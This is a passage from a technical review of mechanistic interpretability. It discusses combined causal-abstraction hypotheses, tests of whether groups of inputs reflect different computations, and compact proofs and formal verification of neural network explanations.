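They measure faithfulness by IIA, and there is a trade-off between the two. Leaving every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and a strength of 0. Claiming that the network always starts with *X* + *Y* gives a strength of 1, but many swaps fail. The researcher chooses the lowest acceptable IIA, called λ, and a program tries to cover as many inputs as possible:

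1. For each hypothesis, it ranks the unassigned inputs by their number of edges in that hypothesis's graph.
2. It goes down the ranking and adds inputs as long as the average IIA within the set is at least λ.
3. The hypothesis with the largest set keeps those inputs, and the program removes them from all the graphs.
4. It repeats this until no hypothesis can take any more inputs, and leaves the rest to the trivial model.

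Pîslar and colleagues give a small example with eight inputs, two hypotheses and a λ of 0.4. One hypothesis covers five inputs, with an IIA of 0.45. The other has no successful swaps among the remaining three inputs, so those inputs go to the trivial model. The strength is therefore 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.

The program scores only swaps between inputs assigned to the same hypothesis. In the example with three ranges of *X*, it would never test a swap between a sum with *X* = 2 and one with *X* = 5, so it can't confirm that the network changes its method between them. It also returns lists of inputs, not rules such as "*X* is at most 3". Someone would still have to find such a rule, or train a classifier, as Li and colleagues do.

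### How much combining helps

A combined model covers at least as many inputs as its best part, because the program starts with that part's largest set of inputs and only adds to it. The useful measure is therefore how many inputs the other hypotheses add.

In the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to layer 7, where every non-trivial hypothesis had been only partly accurate. With λ between 0.9 and 1, combinations covered more inputs than single hypotheses. For example, combining "*X* + *Y*" with "*X*" or "*Y*" did better than any of the three alone, and combining all the hypotheses did best. At λ = 0.8, the advantage disappeared. These results are hard to attribute to ineffective patches, since a patch with no effect passes only when both sums have the same value of *P*, which for any single hypothesis is true of at most 10 per cent of the inputs.

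Their second task has prompts of the form

$$OP_1\big(OP_2(X)\ B\ OP_3(Y)\big) =$$

where *X* and *Y* are true or false, *B* is "and" or "or", and each *OP* either negates what follows or leaves it alone. This gives 64 possible inputs. GPT-2-small, trained until it answered all of them correctly, could work out the expression in brackets first and then apply *OP*<sub>1</sub>. It could also apply *OP*<sub>1</sub> to each part first, using De Morgan's laws, by which ¬(¬*X* ∧ *Y*) is the same as *X* ∨ ¬*Y*.

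Pîslar and colleagues tested hypotheses with one intermediate variable from either approach, using the activations after layer 10. At 100 per cent faithfulness, these were among the results:

| Hypotheses | Inputs covered by the combination | Inputs covered by one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| *OP*<sub>2</sub> and *OP*<sub>2</sub>(*X*) | 75% | 50% or less |
| *OP*<sub>2</sub> and *OP*<sub>1</sub>(*OP*<sub>2</sub>(*X*)) | 88% | Less than 50% |

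With λ at 0.8, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, alone or combined.

These numbers are less impressive when compared with the network's score without patching. Half the inputs have the same *OP*<sub>2</sub>, so swapping it between them should change nothing. A patch with no effect would therefore cover 50 per cent of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. A second ineffective patch, for *OP*<sub>2</sub>(*X*), could cover half of the rest, for a total of 75 per cent. The first row of the table is thus no better than the result of patches that do nothing.

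The 88 per cent is better evidence if each hypothesis takes only one set of inputs. But the published algorithm lets a hypothesis take another set in a later round, which would raise the total even for ineffective patches. The result at 0.8 is also weak, because for most of these hypotheses the unpatched network already matches the prediction for 75 per cent of pairs.

A combined model also assumes that a single hypothesis is right for each input. This would not work for the entity-binding task, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model adds up three signals for the same prompt.

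### What people still have to do

Li and colleagues write that their method recovers the hypothesis for the logic task "from scratch". The method starts with only the answer as a variable, but people do much of the remaining work. They choose the task, decide which variable to test, and identify what the inputs in a group have in common.

The last step was easy in the logic task because Li and colleagues already knew which properties to check. Even without the formula, a program could try every simple possibility. Six tokens form 15 pairs, and the tokens in each pair are either equal or different. There are 420 ways to join two such comparisons with "and", and *o*<sub>4</sub> is one of them. Ordinary text has no such short list. In the entity-binding task, the groups showed that position matters, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to come up with the lexical and reflexive mechanisms on their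 own.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate explanation, and they call it a "structured program search" rather than a general solution. They mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they warn that when several variables interact, small errors may add up until no large group passes.

This could happen quickly, because an edge requires successful swaps in both directions for every variable. If failures are independent, a density of 0.98 requires each swap to succeed about 99.0 per cent of the time with one variable and 99.7 per cent with three. At a success rate of 95 per cent per swap, the density is 0.90 with one variable but only 0.74 with three.

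Some researchers are trying to remove the need for a person to propose a candidate explanation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) describes a program that learns the high-level variables from a network's activations. Saulus and colleagues assume that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors, and that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds only into it and at least one that depends only on it. They prove that, under these and some further conditions, the activations determine the factors, apart from their order and scale.

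They tried this on five small networks that decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. They gave the program the activations of 96 neurons and set it to find three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. On a measure from 0 to 1 that also detects nonlinear relationships, the best matches scored 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Divisibility by unrelated numbers such as 7 scored at most 0.14.

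The program thus found something related to the expected steps, though the evidence for divisibility by 3 is weak. Saulus and colleagues note that the networks may use another strategy, such as one that works only for numbers up to a million. A person still had to choose the number of factors and guess what each might mean. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing a factor changes the network's output as expected.

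Language models can take over some of the guessing. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on new prompts. This worked better than asking for a single description.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents a circuit that researchers had already located and asked them to explain it. If an experiment refuted the agent's first explanation of a component, the agent had to propose another. The benchmark contained 84 small transformers with known algorithms. Given five possible roles to choose from, the best agent chose the right one for 79 per cent of components, and another agent described the whole task correctly in 83 per cent of cases. The agents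 did worse at describing components in detail, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. They more often failed later, when they planned an incomplete test, wrote faulty code or couldn't settle on an explanation. This suggests that testing an explanation can be harder to automate than proposing one, though newer models may do better.

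It is also hard to tell whether an agent has discovered anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with six published circuit analyses. The agent did fairly well, but so did a language model that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. The model underlying both systems appeared to have memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues.

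In other cases, the published explanation was itself doubtful. Researchers had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored well without explaining what the head does the rest of the time.

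## Checking that the groups reflect different computations

Almost any hypothesis fits some set of inputs if the set is small enough. A single input has no pairs to test, and any two inputs with an edge between them form a perfect group. Li and colleagues set the minimum group size at two, so their search would accept such a pair. Before drawing conclusions from a division of the inputs, researchers need to check that chance could not easily have produced it. They also need to check that the network computes differently in each group, which is harder.

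### How large a group chance can produce

Suppose that each pair of inputs has an edge with probability *p*, independently of all other pairs. Among *n* inputs, the expected number of cliques with *k* members is

$$E_k = \binom{n}{k}\, p^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

The first factor counts the possible sets of *k* inputs, and the second is the probability that every pair in such a set has an edge. The entity-binding experiment had 512 prompts and a density of 24 per cent, which gives:

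| Members | Expected number of cliques |
|---|---|
| 7 | 169 |
| 8 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.0003 |

The largest clique in a random graph of this kind therefore usually has seven or eight members. Lowering the required density to 0.98 makes no difference at this size, because even a group of ten has only 45 pairs, and one missing edge would reduce its density to 0.978.

The group Li and colleagues found is almost certainly larger. If the questions are spread evenly, about 205 of the 512 prompts ask about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, and even a quarter of these would be about 50 prompts.

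But a random graph is too weak a baseline, because real edges are not independent. Two prompts about the same position would have an edge even if the swap did nothing, so an ineffective swap would produce ten cliques of about 51 prompts each. Prompts also differ in how easily they pass, and those with a strong position signal will have many edges, many of them to one another.

A stricter comparison would keep both of these things fixed. The researcher would leave pairs of prompts about the same position unchanged and shuffle the other edges so that every prompt keeps the same number of them. To do this, the researcher could repeatedly pick two edges, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B, as long as the prompts in each new pair are about different positions and don't already share an edge. After many exchanges, the researcher would run the same search on the shuffled graph. If it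 regularly finds groups as large as the original one, the size of the original group is not evidence that its members belong together.

This comparison can also be too strict. Suppose 200 inputs form a perfect clique and the other 312 have no edges. No exchange is possible, so shuffling leaves the graph unchanged, even though the hypothesis clearly holds for those 200 inputs. A group may therefore be real even if it doesn't beat the shuffled graphs, though beating them is good evidence for it.

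New inputs provide a more direct test. If a group arose by chance, its members have nothing in common for a classifier to learn, so the new prompts the classifier selects should have a density of about 24 per cent. The classifiers in the entity-binding experiment selected prompts with densities of 81 and 97 per cent, which neither chance nor the pairs that would pass without patching can explain.

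### Different circuits for the same computation

Even if the boundary between two groups is real, the network may use the same mechanism for both. The best evidence for this comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, in which Makou, Niu and colleagues looked for circuits on inputs that differ only in how common their words are.

Makou and colleagues studied a simple copying task. The model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. They divided the words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixes all four. They used only lowercase words and gave each band the same distribution of word lengths. They then ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, producing 75 circuits.

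The circuits looked specialised at first. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the largest model, the circuits for rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on common words, while the circuits for common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do. They started with the edges that appear in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the edges that appear in only one. If the edges from the rare-word circuits did something special for rare words, adding them should help mainly with rare words. The measure is

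$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition}}$$

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, at 81 per cent. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they do.

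The universal core alone kept 14 to 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in all models with more than 70 million weights. Either edges from a single band or edges shared by most bands can therefore fill much of the gap. This suggests that the network has several interchangeable routes, and that small differences between inputs determine which one survives ACDC's pruning. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data.

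A further experiment swapped the residual stream at the last token between inputs from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source input at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made little difference whether the two inputs came from the same band. However, Makou and colleagues report the results for the best layer, which is late in the network, where swapping the whole vector mostly copies a finished answer. The bands evidently encode the answer in the same way, but the network could still have reached it by different steps in different bands.

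### Whether the tests could have found a difference

A negative result means little if the method would miss real differences, so Makou and colleagues ran a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from earlier in the prompt or give an answer it memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads from three of the four layers damaged only copying, and removing the MLP blocks from the same layers damaged only memory.

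The procedure that had found no difference between the frequency bands found a clear difference between the rules in all six models. Adding one rule's edges gave no benefit on the other rule, with an average transfer efficiency of −6 per cent. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule. The control shows that the tests can detect two well-separated routes, but they might still miss the partly overlapping mechanisms that are likely in a pretrained language model.

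The tests could also miss small effects. Depending on the model, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit's own condition. Edges from one condition did help slightly more on that condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute this to how they corrupt the other edges, because the advantage disappears when they replace activations with zeros instead.

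That argument is not very convincing for the three largest models. With zeros, adding the edges raised their accuracy by less than half a point in any condition, so there was hardly anything to compare. With average activations, the advantage grew to between 5 and 7 points, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation therefore remains possible.

The study also tracks only edges between whole components, so it would miss a head that sends different signals along the same edge, as Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2-small, or one that performs different functions at different tokens. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94 to 99 per cent. One of the five models had a significant advantage of 1.9 points for the circuits' own band.

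The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep all outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation, as opposed to edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. In the largest model, the universal core scores about 12 per cent at edge level and about 97 per cent at source level. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect on every group of inputs under source-level evaluation, so comparing circuits across groups would reveal little.

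### Why other studies find several mechanisms

These results don't contradict the evidence that some tasks involve several mechanisms, because the studies varied different things and used different tests:

| Study | What differed between inputs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues, copying | How common the words are | Add one condition's edges to a shared core | Most of the gain carries over |
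| Makou and colleagues, two rules | Which rule applies | The same | No gain carries over |
| Rai and colleagues | Wording, number of items, position, names or letters | Run one variant's circuit on another variant | Mostly one-way transfer; 7 of 136 pairs fail both ways |
| Franco and colleagues | Order of the names, wording | Compare the signals between heads | Two families of circuits in GPT-2-small |

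Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule unchanged, but reversing the order of two names can change which cue identifies the right one. A network is therefore more likely to treat prompts differently when they differ in name order than when they differ only in word frequency.

The tests also use different criteria for failure. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for common words scored 72 per cent on rarer words, compared with about 83 per cent for the rarer words' own circuits. Under Rai and colleagues' standard, this would probably be a failed transfer. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. Circuit size can't explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, but differences between repeated searches might.

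Failures in both directions are stronger evidence that two groups reflect different computations. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words did at least as well on common words as the circuits found on common words, so the word-frequency bands showed no two-way failure on average. One could check the seven pairs further by repeating each search several times and then adding each variant's own edges to a shared core.

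Some differences may also be gradual, but a program that has to return groups will still draw a boundary. In Qwen, Rai and colleagues found that circuits for questions about neighbouring boxes have an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap falls steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and eighth boxes, and transfer weakens in the same way. This looks more like a mixture of signals whose strengths shift with position, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues described, than like two separate mechanisms.

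### Many explanations for one small network

Even when an explanation passes every test, other explanations can pass too. Méloux and colleagues counted these alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively, including their small "exclusive or" network, in which two incompatible algorithms had both reached a perfect IIA.

They first tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. They then looked for the logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could represent. A neuron can often represent more than one. Suppose its activation is 0.5*p* + 0.5*q*, which is 0 if both inputs are false, 0.5 if one is true and 1 if both are. If any value above 0.25 counts as "true", the neuron computes "*p* or *q*". If only values above 0.75 count, it computes "*p* and *q*". On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500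 in total across all the circuits.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are 56 ways to build "exclusive or" from simple gates within the network's depth. They tested two of these and found 159 perfect alignment maps in total.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignment maps grew from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

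A network with two true-or-false inputs allows few tests that could expose a wrong explanation, so the problem may be milder for richer tasks. But dividing the inputs into groups brings the problem back, because each group has fewer inputs to test. For example, in a group where *p* is always false, "exclusive or", "or" and "copy *q*" all give the same answers.

This matters when one hypothesis passes on the first group and another passes on the second. If the first hypothesis also passes on the second group and on swaps between the groups, there is no reason to think that the network uses different computations for them. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But anyone who claims that two groups reflect different computations has to rule out a single explanation that covers both.

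### The price of an extra group

Splitting the inputs more finely makes it easier to find a hypothesis that fits each group, until every input has its own. There has to be some cost for adding groups. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure the quality of an explanation by its description length, the number of bits needed to communicate what the network does:

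$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term is the length of the explanation, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. By this standard, an extra group is worth having if it shortens the corrections by more bits than it takes to describe the group.

The random graph with 512 inputs shows how this works. At a density of 24 per cent, recording that a particular pair has an edge takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.24), or about 2.06 bits. Naming a clique saves these bits for every pair inside it, but one has to specify its members:

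| Members of the clique | Bits saved | Bits needed to name the members |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43 | 51 |
| 8 | 58 | 57 |
| 50 | 2,522 | 232 |

Chance produces many cliques of seven, and they are not worth naming. A clique of eight is barely worth naming, while a clique of 50 easily is. The calculation should include only pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change. Otherwise, any set of prompts about the same position would look like a valuable discovery.

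Describing a group with a rule takes far fewer bits than listing its prompts. Listing 205 of 512 prompts takes about 490 bits, while the rule "position 0, 1, 2 or 9" takes ten, one for each possible position, and also applies to new prompts. If each group has its own hypothesis, the bits needed to state those hypotheses count too.

Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum faithfulness and then look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, rather than simply minimising the total. They also let researchers measure faithfulness only on the inputs those researchers care about. If researchers choose those inputs after seeing where the hypothesis works, the description of the choice should count as part of the explanation.

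Description length still depends on the reader. "Position" is a short description only for someone who already has the concept, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals and knowledge. Description length is therefore better for comparing explanations that use the same vocabulary than for giving a single explanation an absolute score.

### From experiment to claim

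Neuroscientists have faced similar problems for decades. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on this history to separate several steps between an experiment and a claim about a mechanism. Since every result depends partly on how researchers measure it, they should first ask how much of it would survive a different measurement. They should then ask:

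- whether they have chosen the right thing to study, such as a neuron, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons;
- whether the network uses the information it represents;
- what role a component plays, beyond having some effect;
- how the roles of different components depend on one another;
- what stays the same under other conditions or in other networks.

A study can address some of these questions and not others. For example, a classifier that separates two groups by their SAE features doesn't show whether the network uses the difference between them.

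Removing a component can also mislead researchers about what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disturbs other regions that depend on this one. In language models, removal can also understate a component's role, because later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head.

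An experiment on mice shows how to distinguish separate routes from redundant ones. While the mice waited to make a movement, experimenters briefly silenced a planning area in one half of the brain, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the wait ended. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that either half can maintain the plan and help restore the other.

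The same design works for groups of inputs. Suppose researchers think that a network uses route A for group 1 and route B for group 2. They can remove each route separately and then both together:

| Removed | If each group has its own route | If either route is enough for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | Only group 1 fails | Neither group fails |
| Route B | Only group 2 fails | Neither group fails |
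| Both routes | Both groups fail | Both groups fail |

Makou and colleagues saw the first pattern when they removed attention heads and MLP blocks from their models with two rules.

Looking for what stays the same across runs may lead researchers to describe the network at a different level. In the copying task, individual edges changed from run to run, but the heads associated with a familiar two-step mechanism were concentrated in the universal core. Some of these heads record which token came before each token, and induction heads then use this record. A description based on these two steps is more stable than a list of edges.

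### A checklist for groups

1. Fix the hypothesis, the alignment map and the density threshold before looking at the groups.
2. Score only the swaps that should change the output, or compare the results with no patching.
3. Compare the groups with those from shuffled graphs and with random groups of the same size.
4. State a rule for membership and test it on new inputs. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), for example, the experimenters fit a direction on four fifths of the data, then erase it or swap its value on the remaining fifth.
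5. Repeat the search within each group, and check that the groups differ by more than the repeated runs do.
6. Try each group's hypothesis and circuit on the other groups, keeping only the selected edges.
7. Remove the proposed routes separately and together.
8. Report the smallest difference that the tests could reliably detect.

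## Proving that an explanation holds

The tests described so far all use samples. A hypothesis that passes on 512 prompts may fail on the next one, and researchers can rarely run a network on every possible input. To go beyond the sample, they can either prove a claim for a whole set of inputs or calculate how far a sample's result could be from the true average. Proofs usually divide the inputs into groups, because one argument can cover many inputs only if the network treats them alike in some known way.

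### The regions a ReLU network creates

A network with ReLU neurons already divides its inputs into regions. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) from two inputs outputs 0 on one side of the line *x* + *y* = 1 and *x* + *y* − 1 on the other. The lines for all the neurons in a hidden layer cut the plane into regions. Each neuron is either on or off throughout a region, so the network computes a single affine function there (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant).

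This makes exact proofs possible, because an affine function on a polygon reaches its largest value at a corner. To prove that the output never exceeds 5 in such a region, one only has to check the corners, even though the region contains infinitely many inputs.

The difficulty is the number of regions. Ten neurons with two inputs draw ten lines. Each new line adds one region, plus another for every earlier line it crosses, and ten lines form 45 pairs that can cross. The maximum is therefore

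$$1 + 10 + \binom{10}{2} = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56$$

For *n* neurons in one layer and *d* inputs, the maximum is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

This gives about 19 trillion regions for 100 neurons and 10 inputs. A ReLU layer the size of an MLP layer in GPT-2-small, with 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, could have more than 10<sup>700</sup>. For deeper networks, *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives an upper limit of 2<sup>*N*</sup> regions for *N* ReLU neurons, and proves that each region is a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape without dents, in any number of dimensions).

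Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed describing networks by groups of similar regions. They gave each region a code that records which neurons are on. Neighbouring regions differ in only one neuron, so their affine functions are usually similar. A feature could then be a group of nearby regions that transform their inputs in similar ways.

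When Black and colleagues clustered inputs to GPT-2-small by these codes, many clusters had a clear meaning, such as different terms for the patients in a medical trial. In InceptionV1, boundaries between regions were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, but not in an untrained network. However, they also found directions that kept one meaning across many regions, and such directions are much easier to work with. They were unsure whether the extra complexity of using regions was worth it.

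Grouping similar regions also removes the property that made proofs possible, because the network no longer computes a single affine function across each group. Transformers have no exact linear regions, because attention is not piecewise linear.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use an explanation of the network to divide the inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, on Max-of-K, a task in which the network reads *K* numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiment, the network reads four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

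Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs. In the simplest proof, brute force, the program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

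The explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4.

A shorter proof uses only part of this explanation. Suppose the input is 12, 40, 7, 25. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get this input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. These have the same largest and last numbers as the original, and at most one other number. There are only about 87,000 combinations of a largest, last and third number, each with a few variants, so the program has far fewer cases to check.

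Proofs that are shorter still group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the worst of them occurs, instead of checking each possible third number. In general, the program assumes that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover behaves in the most harmful way possible. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, gives such parts random values.

| Proof | Proven accuracy, average of 151 networks | Operations |
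|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Small numbers grouped together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy, although the networks' real accuracy is the same. The last two rows show how much a detail of the proof can change the guarantee. Suppose one part of a network contributes −10*y* to a score and another contributes 10*y* + *z*, where *y* is 0 or 1 and *z* lies between 0 and 1. The sum is *z*, so it is never below 0. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately uses *y* = 1 for the first part and *y* = 0 for the second, and gets a bound of −10 + 0 = −10. If it first moves the second part's average for each *y*, which is 10*y* + 0.5, into the first part, the first part becomes 0.5 and the second becomes *z* −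 0.5. The worst cases are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the bound is exactly 0.

Such a proof guarantees the network's accuracy, not the truth of the explanation. It is indirect evidence for the explanation, which made a short proof with a good bound possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes using compact proofs to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any causal-mechanistic explanation.

### Why small errors add up

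The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention scores in their networks come from multiplying several matrices. One simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the product, so approximating the product by that pattern causes only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too loose for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

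The errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to show why they must. If the errors are essentially noise, there may be no short way to show this. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

Depth makes this worse. If *ε<sub>l</sub>* is the largest possible error after layer *l*, a simple bound is

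$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

where *K<sub>l</sub>* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and *e<sub>l</sub>* is the new error it adds. If each of 20 layers could double an error, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to about 1,000.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this bound to try to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it describes the activations of many layers with a single set of features. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof. For a language model with 33 million weights, the proof gives a meaningful bound within an MLP layer but not for the whole model.

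Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the experimenters trained crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer then preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

### Proofs that expose a wrong explanation

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended compact proofs to an MLP block. Their transformers add two numbers *a* and *b* and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the block and what comes out, but not how its neurons do the work. Yip and colleagues found that they approximate an integral:

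$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right] \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here *c* is a possible answer and *k* is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve.

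They used this explanation to bound the approximation's error without running the block on every pair of numbers. They proved that the error is at most 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is only 3 to 5 per cent. The proof does not account for the way gaps between some rectangles partly cancel overlaps between others.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to compare rival explanations of their networks. The networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

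The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. According to the explanation, the symmetry of the task makes the correct answer win by the same margin for every input, so a single run is enough to measure that margin. The program then bounds the difference between the idealised and real networks for each input. If the difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right for that input.

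The proof took about a third as long as brute force. Brute force found all 100 networks essentially perfect, but the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for only 45 of them and close to 0 for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation. An earlier explanation gave a bound of 0 for every network. Intervention experiments had seemed to support that explanation, but they gave similar results on a network for which it could not be true.

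A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since a cleverer proof might succeed. But in this case the researchers learned from the failures which networks to look at again, so the method is partly constructive.

### Guarantees near chosen inputs

Software for verifying neural networks can prove claims about all the points near a given input. That neighbourhood may contain a huge number of linear regions, so the software usually calculates outer bounds on the network's output instead of checking each region.

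In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use such software to find circuits in small image classifiers. They feed the same image to the full network and to a copy in which only the circuit is active, and use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout the neighbourhood. The search removes a component only if this proof succeeds.

On handwritten digits, circuits from an ordinary search with sampled inputs passed this stricter test only 19 per cent of the time. The proven circuits always passed and were slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13. But finding one took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for the ordinary search.

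*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verification to SAEs and transcoders, mainly for GPT-2. It proves an upper limit on how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the real activations, across a set of activations around a given sentence and its paraphrases. In the first layer, the typical limit is below 1 for every number in the vector. The limit rises in later layers. The largest errors found by direct search also rise, so the increase is not only due to the verifier overestimating the error.

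Training an SAE with verification in mind lowered the limit by about 90 per cent at layer 6. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be guaranteed to stay in the top 20 for all activations in the set. Ladner and Althoff haven't yet proved anything about the whole model. Linking the layers requires every possible output of one block to lie within the set they verified for the next, and at layer 6 that set is still about five times too small.

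### Checking each step of a 2-SAT solver

A proof about outputs can leave the intermediate steps unchecked. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions, called axioms, that also cover the steps. They require one function that translates activations into the explanation's terms and another that translates back. The axioms are:

1. After each step, the explanation's state matches the network's translated state.
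2. This also holds for each step on its own, when that step starts from the network's actual state.
3. Replacing the network's first steps with those of the explanation leaves the output unchanged.
4. Replacing only one step leaves the output unchanged.

Each axiom may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs from a stated distribution. The first and third axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps fails on 5 per cent of inputs, and no two steps fail on the same input, the full explanation fails on every input.

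Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems with 99.8 per cent accuracy. A 2-SAT problem is a logical formula such as

$$(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$$

and the question is whether any choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true. This one is true if *x*<sub>0</sub> is true and the other two are false. The formulas in the experiment have ten such clauses and up to five variables, so there are 32 possible choices.

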